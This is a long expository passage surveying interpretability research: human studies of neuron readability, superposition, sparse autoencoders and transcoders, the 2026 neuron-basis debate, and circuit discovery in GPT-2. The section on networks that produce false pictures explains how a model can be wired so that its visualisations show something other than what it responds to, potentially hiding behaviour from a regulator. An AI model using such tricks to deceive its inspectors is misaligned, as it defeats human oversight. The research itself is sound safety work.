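*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* used a version of the task with better controls to compare neurons with patterns of activation across many neurons. For each of 80 neurons in a network, the team took the 300 photographs that activated it most. They used non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate the whole layer's activations on these photographs as sums of ten recurring patterns, which form a learned dictionary. They kept the pattern that was most often the strongest on those photographs, and tested whether people could recognise what its top images had in common.

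The team recruited 481 people for three experiments, and each participant did 40 trials with either neurons or dictionary patterns. In the second and third experiments, the contrasting images came from the same categories as the strongly activating ones wherever possible. For example, images for a fish-scale unit would be contrasted with other fish instead of dogs.

| Experiment | Network | Contrasting images | Score with neurons | Score with dictionary patterns |
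|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | Any category | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet50 | Matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG16 | Matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The dictionary patterns were easier to read in all three experiments, and their advantage grew in deeper layers. For ResNet50, the gap widened when it became harder to rule out answers by category, so that shortcut probably did not cause the gap. The absolute scores are less trustworthy, because the researchers reviewed the trials themselves and concluded that their matching had only partly worked.

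*Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a different task and a much smaller group of 22 participants. The study compared neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. For each neuron or component, participants saw one row of pictures ordered from one end of its range to the other and a second row with the same pictures shuffled, and had to pick the row that changed coherently from left to right. In every layer, they did better on average with principal components. The task is fairly undemanding, since a person can see that pictures change in an orderly way without being able to say what is changing. But using components also leaves far fewer things to examine. In one layer, 42 components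 account for 80% of the variation in activations, compared with 2,782 neurons for the same share.

### Are more capable models easier to read?

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues used the two-photograph task to compare nine vision models, testing 80 units from each. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* reports that they concluded more capable models are not necessarily easier to interpret. People scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. But the order reverses when each score is compared with a baseline, which is what people score with uninformative images. ViT-B/32 is 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 is 23 points above. Differences of a few points between models in the older studies therefore mean little.

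*Capability ≠ Interpretability* replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that could not be solved by elimination. Participants saw a synthetic image for a feature, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps of where it was active in those photographs. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, while others described the feature in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to express a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. The analysis covers 377 participants and six vision transformers.

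On the clicking task, where chance is 50, a model trained on labelled photographs scored 86. Four newer general-purpose models of the same size class scored lower: 79.7 for CLIP, 79.6 for DINOv3, 71.4 for SigLIP and 71 for DINOv2. People felt most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest clicking score, so confidence is evidently a poor guide to whether someone has understood a feature.

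The study shows that models that perform better on visual tasks don't automatically have more readable features, but six models are too few to support the researchers' conclusion that performance and readability are unrelated. Models that were better at dividing images into labelled regions tended to have less plausible descriptions (a correlation of −0.77), and the sample is too small to tell whether this is chance. Features were easier to understand when they were active in small, well-defined regions, and DINOv3, whose training encourages such features, did better than DINOv2.

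### Networks that produce false pictures

Someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show almost anything, as Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) demonstrated in *Don't trust your eyes*. One of their methods exploits the fact that feature visualisation starts from noise and never passes through anything resembling a photograph. A simple classifier, E, can therefore tell the two situations apart, and outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. Suppose that F is a unit that responds to feathers and D is a unit that responds to doughnuts. The researchers wire up three new units:

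B = ReLU(D − k · E)

C = ReLU(F − k · (1 − E))

A = B + C

The number k is very large. On a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A equals F, the feather unit. During feature visualisation, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. Following the gradient then produces a picture of a doughnut, although A does not respond to doughnuts in any real photograph.

Geirhos and colleagues did this for the whole last layer of Inception V1, and could replace a unit's picture with another unit's or with the Mona Lisa. Occasional mistakes by the classifier lowered the network's accuracy only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually activate units far more strongly than any photograph does, so the team added filters that switch on only at those extreme levels. All 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 then produced nearly identical pictures, and the network's accuracy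 did not change.

A company could in principle use such tricks to hide something from a regulator who inspects its model this way. The researchers don't know whether this will ever be realistic. They were more interested in whether ordinary networks also process synthetic images differently from photographs.

To find out, they visualised units in the last layer of an unaltered Inception V1, where each unit stands for a known category, and compared the activations that these pictures and real photographs produced in every earlier layer. If the picture for the "cat" unit shows what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. In the first two thirds of the layers, its activations resembled those from cat photographs about as little as activations from photographs of unrelated categories did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

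Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. That conclusion seems fair about the route images take through the network, at least for this network and this visualisation method. But synthetic images can give useful hints about which photographs will activate a unit. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiments predicted this much better with synthetic images than with none.

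### What a maximum can and cannot tell

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a theorem about what a unit's most extreme images can guarantee when someone uses them to predict its activation on another input. A visualisation of this kind approximates the input that activates the unit most. The theorem assumes that this input is known exactly, along with the input that activates the unit least and the activation on each.

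Between x = 0 and x = 1, the functions f(x) = x and g(x) = x²⁰ both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. But at x = 0.8, f gives 0.8 and g gives about 0.01. Someone who knows only the minimum and maximum therefore can't tell which function they have.

A guess halfway between the minimum and maximum activation is never off by more than half the range. The theorem states that for neural networks in general, no prediction based on the extremes can guarantee a smaller error, even if the function is known to always rise, as f and g do. Nor can the extremes guarantee a correct prediction of whether the activation will be nearer the top or the bottom of its range. Such guarantees are possible only under very strong assumptions, for example that the function is a straight line in a single variable.

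This is a worst-case result, covering every function that a network could compute and every possible input, most of which would look like static. Trained networks and real photographs are a far narrower set of cases, and the theorem doesn't settle how well pictures work there. It also assumes that the extremes are the only evidence, whereas a researcher can look at the weights or record activations on other images. But it does rule out treating a picture as proof of what an unknown unit does. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them. They suggest combining the pictures with real examples, but note that people can manipulate the examples too.

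### The BERT illusion

Gradient ascent suits images because a pixel can become slightly brighter, whereas a word can't turn into a slightly different word, so researchers studying language models rely heavily on top-activating examples. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that these examples can be very convincing but misleading. BERT, an older Google language model, represents a sentence as 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as the activation of one neuron.

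For neuron 221, the top examples among 164,246 questions from the website Quora included several that asked about the meaning of a song. The neuron seemed to detect song titles, or perhaps questions of that form. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples included some that began with a date and reported an event. In a collection of novels, they included sentences about characters taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Each list on its own would have supported a simple label for the neuron.

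The team then checked whether neuron 221 was unusual. Two people looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for individual neurons and in only 14% of the random selections. But both found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 numbers. A shared theme among the top examples is therefore not evidence that a neuron has a special role. Across the team's four datasets, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns.

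Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Sentences on similar topics have similar activations, so they form clusters. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space of possible activations. The sentences farthest along any direction in one dataset will usually belong to the same cluster, so they will have something in common even if the direction itself has no meaning. In another dataset, the sentences farthest along that direction will belong to a different cluster. Bolukbasi and colleagues also trace the illusion to people's readiness to see patterns. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets of examples, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

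### Why weak activations matter

Top examples leave out most of what a unit does. A unit might have an activation of 10 on each of 20 photographs of feathers and 3 on each of 2,000 photographs of grass. Its top nine examples would all show feathers, but grass would account for 6,000 of its total activation of 6,200. Later layers also receive the weak activations and may depend on them.

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) similarly argues that methods that consider only activations above a high threshold may classify part of a network as uninterpretable when it has a clear meaning at lower activations, or as interpretable when its lower activations have no clear meaning.

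In BERT, examining the whole range of a neuron's activations revealed some meaning that holds across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each dataset's sentences into five groups, from a neuron's lowest activations to its highest, and counted how often particular words appeared in each group. Among the Quora questions, for example, "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 rose. Within a single dataset, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend of this kind, compared with 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% did so in all four datasets, but almost none would by chance.

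Common words such as "can", "is" and "are" had the most such trends. A reader would probably not notice a gradual change in the frequency of "is" from ten sentences, particularly if all ten were about songs. Bolukbasi and colleagues advise researchers to test any interpretation on several datasets, and the advice applies equally to neuron labels that a language model writes from top examples.

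## Are single neurons the right units of explanation?

BERT's neuron 221 seemed to detect song titles in one dataset and dated events in another. Such inconsistency makes it hard to explain a network one neuron at a time. For several years, most mechanistic interpretability researchers thought neurons were the wrong unit of explanation, and they trained additional networks to find better ones. In autumn 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that the field had reached this conclusion by misreading the early evidence.

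### Cats, cars and superposition

The most famous polysemantic neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It is in InceptionV1, the image classifier from the experiments with synthetic images. *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay on circuits, also showed a car detector whose output seemed to spread into several neurons that detect dogs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues took this to mean that the network was storing its car signal among unrelated neurons so that later neurons could recover it.

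Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) first stated this idea in full in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A layer with n neurons has at most n directions at right angles to each other, but when n is large, it has far more that are *almost* at right angles. A network can use these directions if it can tolerate some interference.

For a small example, take two units that have to store three features. Give each feature a direction, 120 degrees apart:

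w₁ = (1, 0)  w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)  w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores the features that are present by adding up their directions. A later neuron reads a feature back by taking the dot product of this sum with the feature's direction (multiplying matching entries and adding the products) and setting the result to zero if it is negative.

| Features present | Activations of the two units | Readings for features 1, 2 and 3 |
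|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single feature perfectly, but two at once come out at half strength, and all three cancel out. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how rare the features are. If each occurs in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any of the features contain more than one. However, neither unit can be labeled with a single feature. The first is positive for feature 1 and negative for the other two.

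The small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* learned such arrangements, including triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

A polysemantic neuron is also not proof of superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Suppose two units store just two features, in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each unit responds to both features, so both units are polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because the network has no more features than units and the directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere.

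### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If a network stores its features in superposition, the useful units are directions, which researchers then have to identify. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues looked for such directions in a one-layer transformer, which they called the simplest language model "we profoundly don't understand". They decomposed its MLP activations into more features than the MLP has neurons.

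Their tool was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network with two halves. If x is the list of activations at some point in the model, the encoder turns it into a much longer list f, the sparse code, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation of x:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

Each column of W_dec is one item in the learned dictionary, and the matching entry of f states how much of that item to add. Training adjusts all of these weights to minimise

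‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term penalises inaccurate copies, the second penalises codes with many or large entries, and λ sets the balance between them. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest entries of f. Researchers then label each dictionary item much as they would a neuron, usually from the texts that activate it most.

In the triangle example, an SAE with w₁, w₂ and w₃ as its dictionary could encode the activations (1, 0) as (1, 0, 0) and decode them exactly. With the same weights, the mixture (0.5, 0.87) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0), which decodes to (0.25, 0.43). The SAE has identified the right two features, but the reconstruction is half as long as the original.

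A transcoder has the same two halves as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP's *output* from its *input*, so the first term of its loss is ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖². Whereas an SAE describes what a set of activations contains, a transcoder approximates the MLP's computation and can replace that layer. Researchers therefore often use transcoders to trace how one feature leads to another.

### What the rewriting loses

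An SAE's copy of a model's activations is never perfect, so its dictionary items leave part of the activations unexplained. Researchers can test how much this matters by replacing the original activations with the copy and measuring how well the model still predicts text.

Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a single layer typically reduced a language model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Studying how features affect each other requires SAEs in several layers, which could make the damage worse. He also objected to how most papers reported the damage. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much more serious than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements in a model take the most computing power, but the two rises look equal on the usual linear scale. Neel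 Nanda, who led the work on the network that adds modulo 113, replied that this seemed true but that it is difficult to convert loss into computing power reliably.

SAEs also do not reliably find a single set of features. A larger dictionary may split one feature into several narrower ones. A specific feature may also absorb part of a general one. For example, a feature for words beginning with S may not activate on "snake" because a snake feature activates instead. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports instability in transcoders trained on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, a Google model, from different random starting points. In a dictionary of a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other run.

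Bushnaq's more basic objection is that the features a model works with need not form a dictionary for its activations. If they don't, even a perfect sparse autoencoder (SAE) could describe the wrong things.

### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

Cammarata, one of the researchers behind the car circuit, has since taken back the original interpretation. Cammarata's informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) proposes as a working hypothesis that a network's own neurons are its natural units and that most of them are readable.

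According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report on the essay, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. He also says that no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons containing the car signal, so a car feature cannot be hidden there. He knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

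The last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata now attributes this to faults in the network's design, which poor visualisation tools made look worse. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with design improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He judges that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small networks, a neuron covers a broader category, rather than responding to more unrelated things as superposition would predict. For example, one neuron responds to many kinds of car, while a larger network has separate neurons for each kind.

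He attributes much of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron gradually extends what it responds to, adding things related to what it already detects. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who looks only at the trained neuron sees two strings that seem unrelated. A person can follow the reason for each step in this process, whereas under superposition the grouping reveals almost nothing, because the network could have grouped things in many other equally good ways.

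Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. Like most current models, it has gated MLP neurons, each of which multiplies two weighted sums of its input after putting one of them through a nonlinear function. The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts these two poles separately. He found that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started could interpret 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

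He cautions that these figures depend on what counts as one thing (for example, whether to separate an idiom from its equivalent in another language), on how deep in the network the neuron is, and above all on how weak an activation still counts. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat", which his tool missed because it looked only at earlier text. He considers the overall score a rough guide, and included it because early readers felt lost without a number.

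To judge that a neuron has one job, we also need something to compare it with. In BERT, random directions seemed as meaningful as neurons, and in the tests on image networks, people did better with principal components or dictionary patterns than with neurons. Dey and colleagues attribute the image result to AlexNet spreading its representations over many neurons. Neurons also came second in ResNet50, which has some of the later improvements, and this weakens the objection Cammarata could make that AlexNet is an old design.

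### The companion paper

A fuller study from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many separate MLPs ("experts") and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

In a test of how many neurons matter at once, setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from its extreme activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%.

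Next they traced what drives each neuron and how later parts of the model use its output, and grouped the results into "modes", or distinct roles in the computation. Most neurons have a single mode, or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect. A Colorado neuron, for example, has a rare second mode for "tornado". By this measure, a neuron that responds to two very different texts can still count as having one role if it does the same thing in both.

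Finally, AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons in plain language, and Tigges and colleagues tested them in three ways:

- Given a description, a second model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- The model could also use the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations. Putting these simulated values in place of the real ones repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that this kind of repair could achieve.
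- From a description, a model could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last result is impressive because a vague or wrong description would be unlikely to lead to record activations. The 95% figure is less impressive because random text is an easy contrast. A description as loose as "American geography" would probably separate Colorado passages from most random ones. By Bushnaq's reasoning, a 2.9% rise in loss may also correspond to a good deal of training in a strong model. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

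### Evidence from other teams

The case for neurons does not depend on Goodfire's work. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons.

Arora and colleagues tested how Llama 3.1 8B chooses a verb that agrees with its subject. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" needs "does", not "do". They looked for the smallest set of units that would preserve the model's preference for the correct verb after they set everything else in the same part of the model to its average value. Previous studies had counted the entries of an MLP's output as its neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations just after the nonlinear function, before the final weights mix them, and needed about 100 times fewer units. With a better method for estimating which units matter, about 200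 neurons preserved the preference almost perfectly, so neurons did as well as SAE features.

This choice matters because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which favors features that line up with individual neurons. Nothing comparable happens in the residual stream. If you rotated all its coordinates and adjusted the surrounding weights to match, the model would behave the same, so there is no reason to expect entry 460 to mean anything in an ordinary model.

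Another advantage of neurons, according to Arora and colleagues, is that they are the model's own parts, so an explanation in terms of neurons has no reconstruction error. But subject-verb agreement in sentences built from templates is a narrow test, and a tie there doesn't show that neurons do as well on everything.

Shabalin and Piotrowski made a broader comparison of neurons with 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. To make neurons comparable to transcoder features, they kept only the strongest 50 or so activations in each layer and treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features.

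| Test | Strongest neurons | Transcoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the MLP's output | Worse | Better |
| Preserving the model's predictions | Better, after a correction | Worse |
| Detecting given concepts with a simple probe | As good or better | |
| Clear theme among the strongest activations | About equal | About equal |
| Clear theme across the whole range of activations | Worse | Better |
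| A feature of its own for a common two-word phrase | Close to 0% of phrases | 75.6% of phrases |

The first two rows measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. A transcoder's output can be numerically closer to the original and still get wrong the parts that affect the next word. Some of what transcoders learn therefore improves the copy but has little to do with the model's behaviour. The pruned neurons in the second row were not quite usable as they were, though. Shabalin and Piotrowski had to train an extra set of weights to correct the pruned output, and without this correction the neurons did badly on both measures.

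They also found that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons, reading and writing in almost the same directions as a single neuron. These copies account for roughly half of all feature activations in the later layers, and they tended to reappear in different training runs. Other features varied more from run to run and did not match how the MLP responds to small changes in its input. Early layers have very few copies, possibly because the neurons there are more polysemantic. The results give a reason to prefer neurons in the second half of a model, while transcoders may still be better for very specific features such as fixed phrases.

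A neuron can also respond to unrelated inputs yet have a consistent effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that activates on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. In both contexts, it makes the word "John" more likely. An automatic description based on what activates the neuron does not mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same moment about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons are usually somewhat worse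 at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### How many neurons does a model need at once?

Goodfire's figures on sparsity came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted how many neurons the model had to keep for each token.

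In all four families of ordinary ("dense") models, the share falls as models grow. In Gemma 3 it drops from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons rises 36-fold over the same range, so the number that the model needs keeps going up:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
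| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The result for Goodfire's model also depends on which neurons are counted and how they are ranked. Tigges and colleagues left alone the shared expert, an MLP that processes every token. If its neurons are counted too, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the figure to 12%.

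Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look selective partly because of the router. A neuron that receives only tokens about computer code, for example, will look selective even if it would respond to many other things. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This test did not include Goodfire's model, in which the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

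These numbers are consistent with the claim that most neurons have one main job, because a neuron can have a clear job and still be one of 286,000 that the model needs to predict the next word. But they weaken the idea that sparsity alone makes a large model manageable.

### Superposition elsewhere in the network

Even if MLP neurons are mostly readable, superposition may occur in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026) argues for this view in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, for well-trained models close to full capacity. She thinks superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that extra machinery to correct the errors would probably use more capacity than superposition saves. The residual stream needs compression much more than the MLP neurons do, because it has fewer entries than a typical MLP has neurons and carries every layer's results.

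Linsefors also cites evidence from a method that splits up a model's *weights* instead of its activations. Individual weights are rarely meaningful in an ordinary network, so weight decomposition looks for larger pieces, and writes a grid of weights W as a sum

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

in which each piece reads one direction, v, and writes to one direction, u. The aim is that on any given input most pieces make no difference. Take the grid with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), in which every output depends on every input. It is the sum of a grid with 1.5 in all four places and a grid with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). On the input (1, 1) the latter grid contributes nothing, and on (1, −1) the former contributes nothing. If the network only ever receives multiples of these two inputs, it has two separate mechanisms, although all four weights are mixed up in both.

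VPD breaks a model into pieces that are parts of the model itself, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can pick up patterns in the activations that the model never uses. Linsefors points out that when Goodfire applied VPD to a language model, it found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there are neurons. We would expect the opposite if the MLPs were performing many more separate computations than they have neurons. However, this evidence depends on how well VPD works, and it could have missed some pieces or merged others.

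*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why crowding in the residual stream is a problem even for someone with a perfect list of units. To find out whether one unit affects another in a later layer, a researcher can take the dot product of the direction the first unit writes and the direction the second unit reads. If those directions are w₁ and w₂ from the triangle, the result is −0.5, which looks like a substantial connection. But the two features could be unrelated and never occur together in real text, in which case the number is only a side effect of fitting three directions into two dimensions. The paper calls connections like this interference weights if they are useless or harmful to the model, and someone who reads the weights as a wiring diagram will find many of them.

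A direction may also not keep the same meaning as it grows stronger, although SAEs, and the labelling of neurons by the tokens they promote, rely on the assumption that it does. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that, when added to a language model's activations, steers it towards four different tasks at four different strengths. He also produced two vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. These results show that a test at one strength may not predict the effect at another, and that testing features one at a time may not predict their combined effect. However, Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, so the experiments do not show that a model's ordinary activations behave this way.

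### From labelled neurons to an explained network

Three researchers were sceptical of Cammarata's essay. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay is little more than a hunch and leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata conceded that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

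"A hunch" was a fair description in October, but it seems too harsh after the companion paper and the results from other teams. Hilton's objection is harder to answer. His figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because knowing what each neuron does is very different from knowing how the network works.

In the network that adds modulo 113, Nanda and colleagues could give most of the 512 neurons a simple label, such as "frequency 42". Those labels do not describe addition, and other teams had to do further work to explain how the neurons jointly produce the waves that the answer depends on. A complete list of labels for the MLP neurons would also leave out the transformer's attention heads.

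Neurons can combine in simple ways. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, another Goodfire study, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly matter together. One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes words that start with a vowel more likely after "an". Removing any one of them does almost no harm, so a researcher who tested them singly might conclude that none matters. Removing all six changes the predictions drastically. The predictions stayed nearly the same when the team kept only these six neurons, plus four that are important almost everywhere, and removed the other 86,000 or so in those layers.

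Shilov and colleagues found thousands of such groups, for tasks such as closing brackets and copying names from earlier text. They then tested the groups on new prompts, and counted a prompt as partly explained if a group of at most 128 neurons accounted for the MLP's contribution in at least one layer. This was true of 10.3% of prompts, and of 3.3% when the group had to do so in at least twelve of the model's 32 layers. They suggest that the remaining prompts may involve computations spread across many neurons, or that their search may have missed the relevant groups.

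Whether a neuron appears to matter can depend on the test. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested the same group of neurons in two ways, by setting their activations to zero and by replacing them with values from other inputs, and the two tests led to completely different conclusions.

Every label also comes from a particular collection of text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that one of the original reasons for studying the inside of language models was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had thought to test. A neuron's label summarises the situations in which researchers have already seen it active. If the neuron has a second role that appears only in an unusual situation missing from the collection, the label will be accurate on all the available text but omit the role that matters.

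## How is a circuit found, and what does it explain?

A complete list of labelled neurons would still be only a parts list. To find out how the parts produce a behaviour together, researchers look for a circuit, and they usually go about it like this:

1. Choose a behaviour and a number that measures it.
2. Write pairs of inputs that differ only in the detail that should change the answer.
3. Remove or swap the activations of one component at a time, and see how far the number moves.
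4. Keep the components that matter, and work out which of them affect which.
5. Describe each component's role in words, and test the description with further interventions.

Sawant and Krejčí describe this as a cycle. If a test fails, the researchers revise their account of the components and go round again.

The classic example comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model continues unfinished sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The researchers wrote 15 templates of this kind and filled them with random names, places and objects.

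They measured the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. It averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one (e^3.56 ≈ 35). The model scored the right name higher in 99.3% of sentences.

### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest way to ablate a component is to set its output to zero. But later components may depend on that output having a typical value, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way. They instead replaced each output with its average over a set of similar sentences. The average keeps whatever those sentences have in common, so the choice of sentences matters. The team used sentences with three unrelated names, like "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". A head's average output then still reflects that a name belongs at this point, but not which name,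 or that one name occurs twice in the original sentence.

Activation patching uses a second input. Suppose the logit difference (Mary minus John) is 3.5 on the original sentence and −3.5 on a copy in which Mary gives the drink. The researcher runs the model on the copy, saves the output of one head, and substitutes it for that head's output in a run on the original sentence. If the difference drops from 3.5 to 1.4, patching that one head has moved it 30% of the way toward its value on the copy, where the model favors John.

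Patching a head affects everything after it, so the result doesn't show whether the head acts on the answer directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which changes only what one chosen later component receives from the head. This let them work backwards from the answer.

### How GPT-2 small picks the name

The researchers first looked for heads that directly affect the answer at the final word, "to". Three heads in layers 9 and 10, which they called name mover heads, raise the score of the right name and on average give it 59% of their attention. To check that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers calculated what each would output if it gave all its attention to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

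Two other heads instead lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guessed that this keeps the model from being overconfident. McDougall and colleagues later identified one of the two as a "copy-suppression" head, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) builds on their work.

The team then investigated why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John. It found that four heads in layers 7 and 8 shape the name movers' queries. These heads attend mainly to the second "John", and when the team patched them, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The team called them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence.

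An S-inhibition head could be passing on the name "John" or the *position* of the first "John". The team separated the two by constructing inputs in which one signal was wrong and the other right. Both matter, but position matters more. The position signal comes from earlier heads that act at the second "John". Giving those heads' outputs a false position did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads, while a false name at the right position did less than 8% as much. So the earlier heads pass on a pointer to the name instead of the name. Researchers who later applied sparse autoencoders to the attention layers concluded that the pointer mainly records whether a name came before or after "and", which is cruder than a position.

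In the order in which the model runs, the circuit works as follows:

| Heads | Where they act | What they do in this sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | Record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal where it is |
| Induction heads | second "John" | Attend to "went", using the previous-token heads' record, and give the same signal |
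| S-inhibition heads | final "to" | Attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from the first |
| Name mover heads | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | final "to" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | final "to" | Take over if the name movers are missing |

The explanation in words is very short: find the names, cross out the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

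### What the name circuit leaves unexplained

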